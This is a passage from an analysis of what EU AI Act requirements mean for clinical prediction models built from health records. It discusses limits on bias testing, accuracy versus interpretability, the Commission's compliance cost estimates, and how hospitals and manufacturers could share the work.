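Saad and colleagues report that the AI-PROGNOSIS team could not check for bias by comparing performance across racial, ethnic and socioeconomic groups, because data protection law and ethics rules prohibited or discouraged collecting the necessary data. Article 4a now offers a clearer legal route for some of these data. Openness also met resistance, because disclosing code and model behaviour can endanger trade secrets or expose a company to liability.

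Saad and colleagues also describe a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easily people can understand it, but they give no figures. Yu and colleagues report that logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.786, only 0.018 below their chosen model. Whether the chosen model's small gain justifies using a model that is harder to understand depends on how many decisions it would change, which the AUC does not measure.

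### Cost and effort

None of the four papers estimates the cost of meeting these objectives. The European Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The study behind the assessment estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

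These figures are forecasts, not records of what providers spent, and they predate the final Act and the Omnibus. They also average over very different sectors. The lower figures seem to understate the cost for a model built from health records, since data preparation alone can take months. But much of that work would be necessary without the Act, so not all of it should count as a compliance cost.

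The quality management system probably accounts for the largest difference between a hospital team and a manufacturer. On the study's figures, a company that spreads the set-up cost over ten products pays €19,300 to €33,000 for each. An established device manufacturer will pay less because it only needs to extend its existing system. A spin-off with a single model must pay the full set-up cost.

Hospital teams often have few resources. Linnaeus University's *doctoral project reuse of health data combing the best of two worlds* lists one doctoral student and four supervisors for the project behind the Kalmar pipeline, with funding from the regional healthcare authority. AI-PROGNOSIS had developers from five organisations and set up its own ethics board. These resources may partly explain why it addressed more of the requirements, although it published less evidence about its models.

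A hospital has other advantages that a manufacturer would have to pay for or negotiate. Its staff can check outcome labels against charts, ask the ward what a timestamp means, and run a model silently on current patients. A manufacturer is more likely to have specialists in risk management, cybersecurity and regulation. If the two work together, the hospital can do most of the checks on data and local performance, while the manufacturer maintains the technical documentation and the quality management system. They should agree on this division before development starts.
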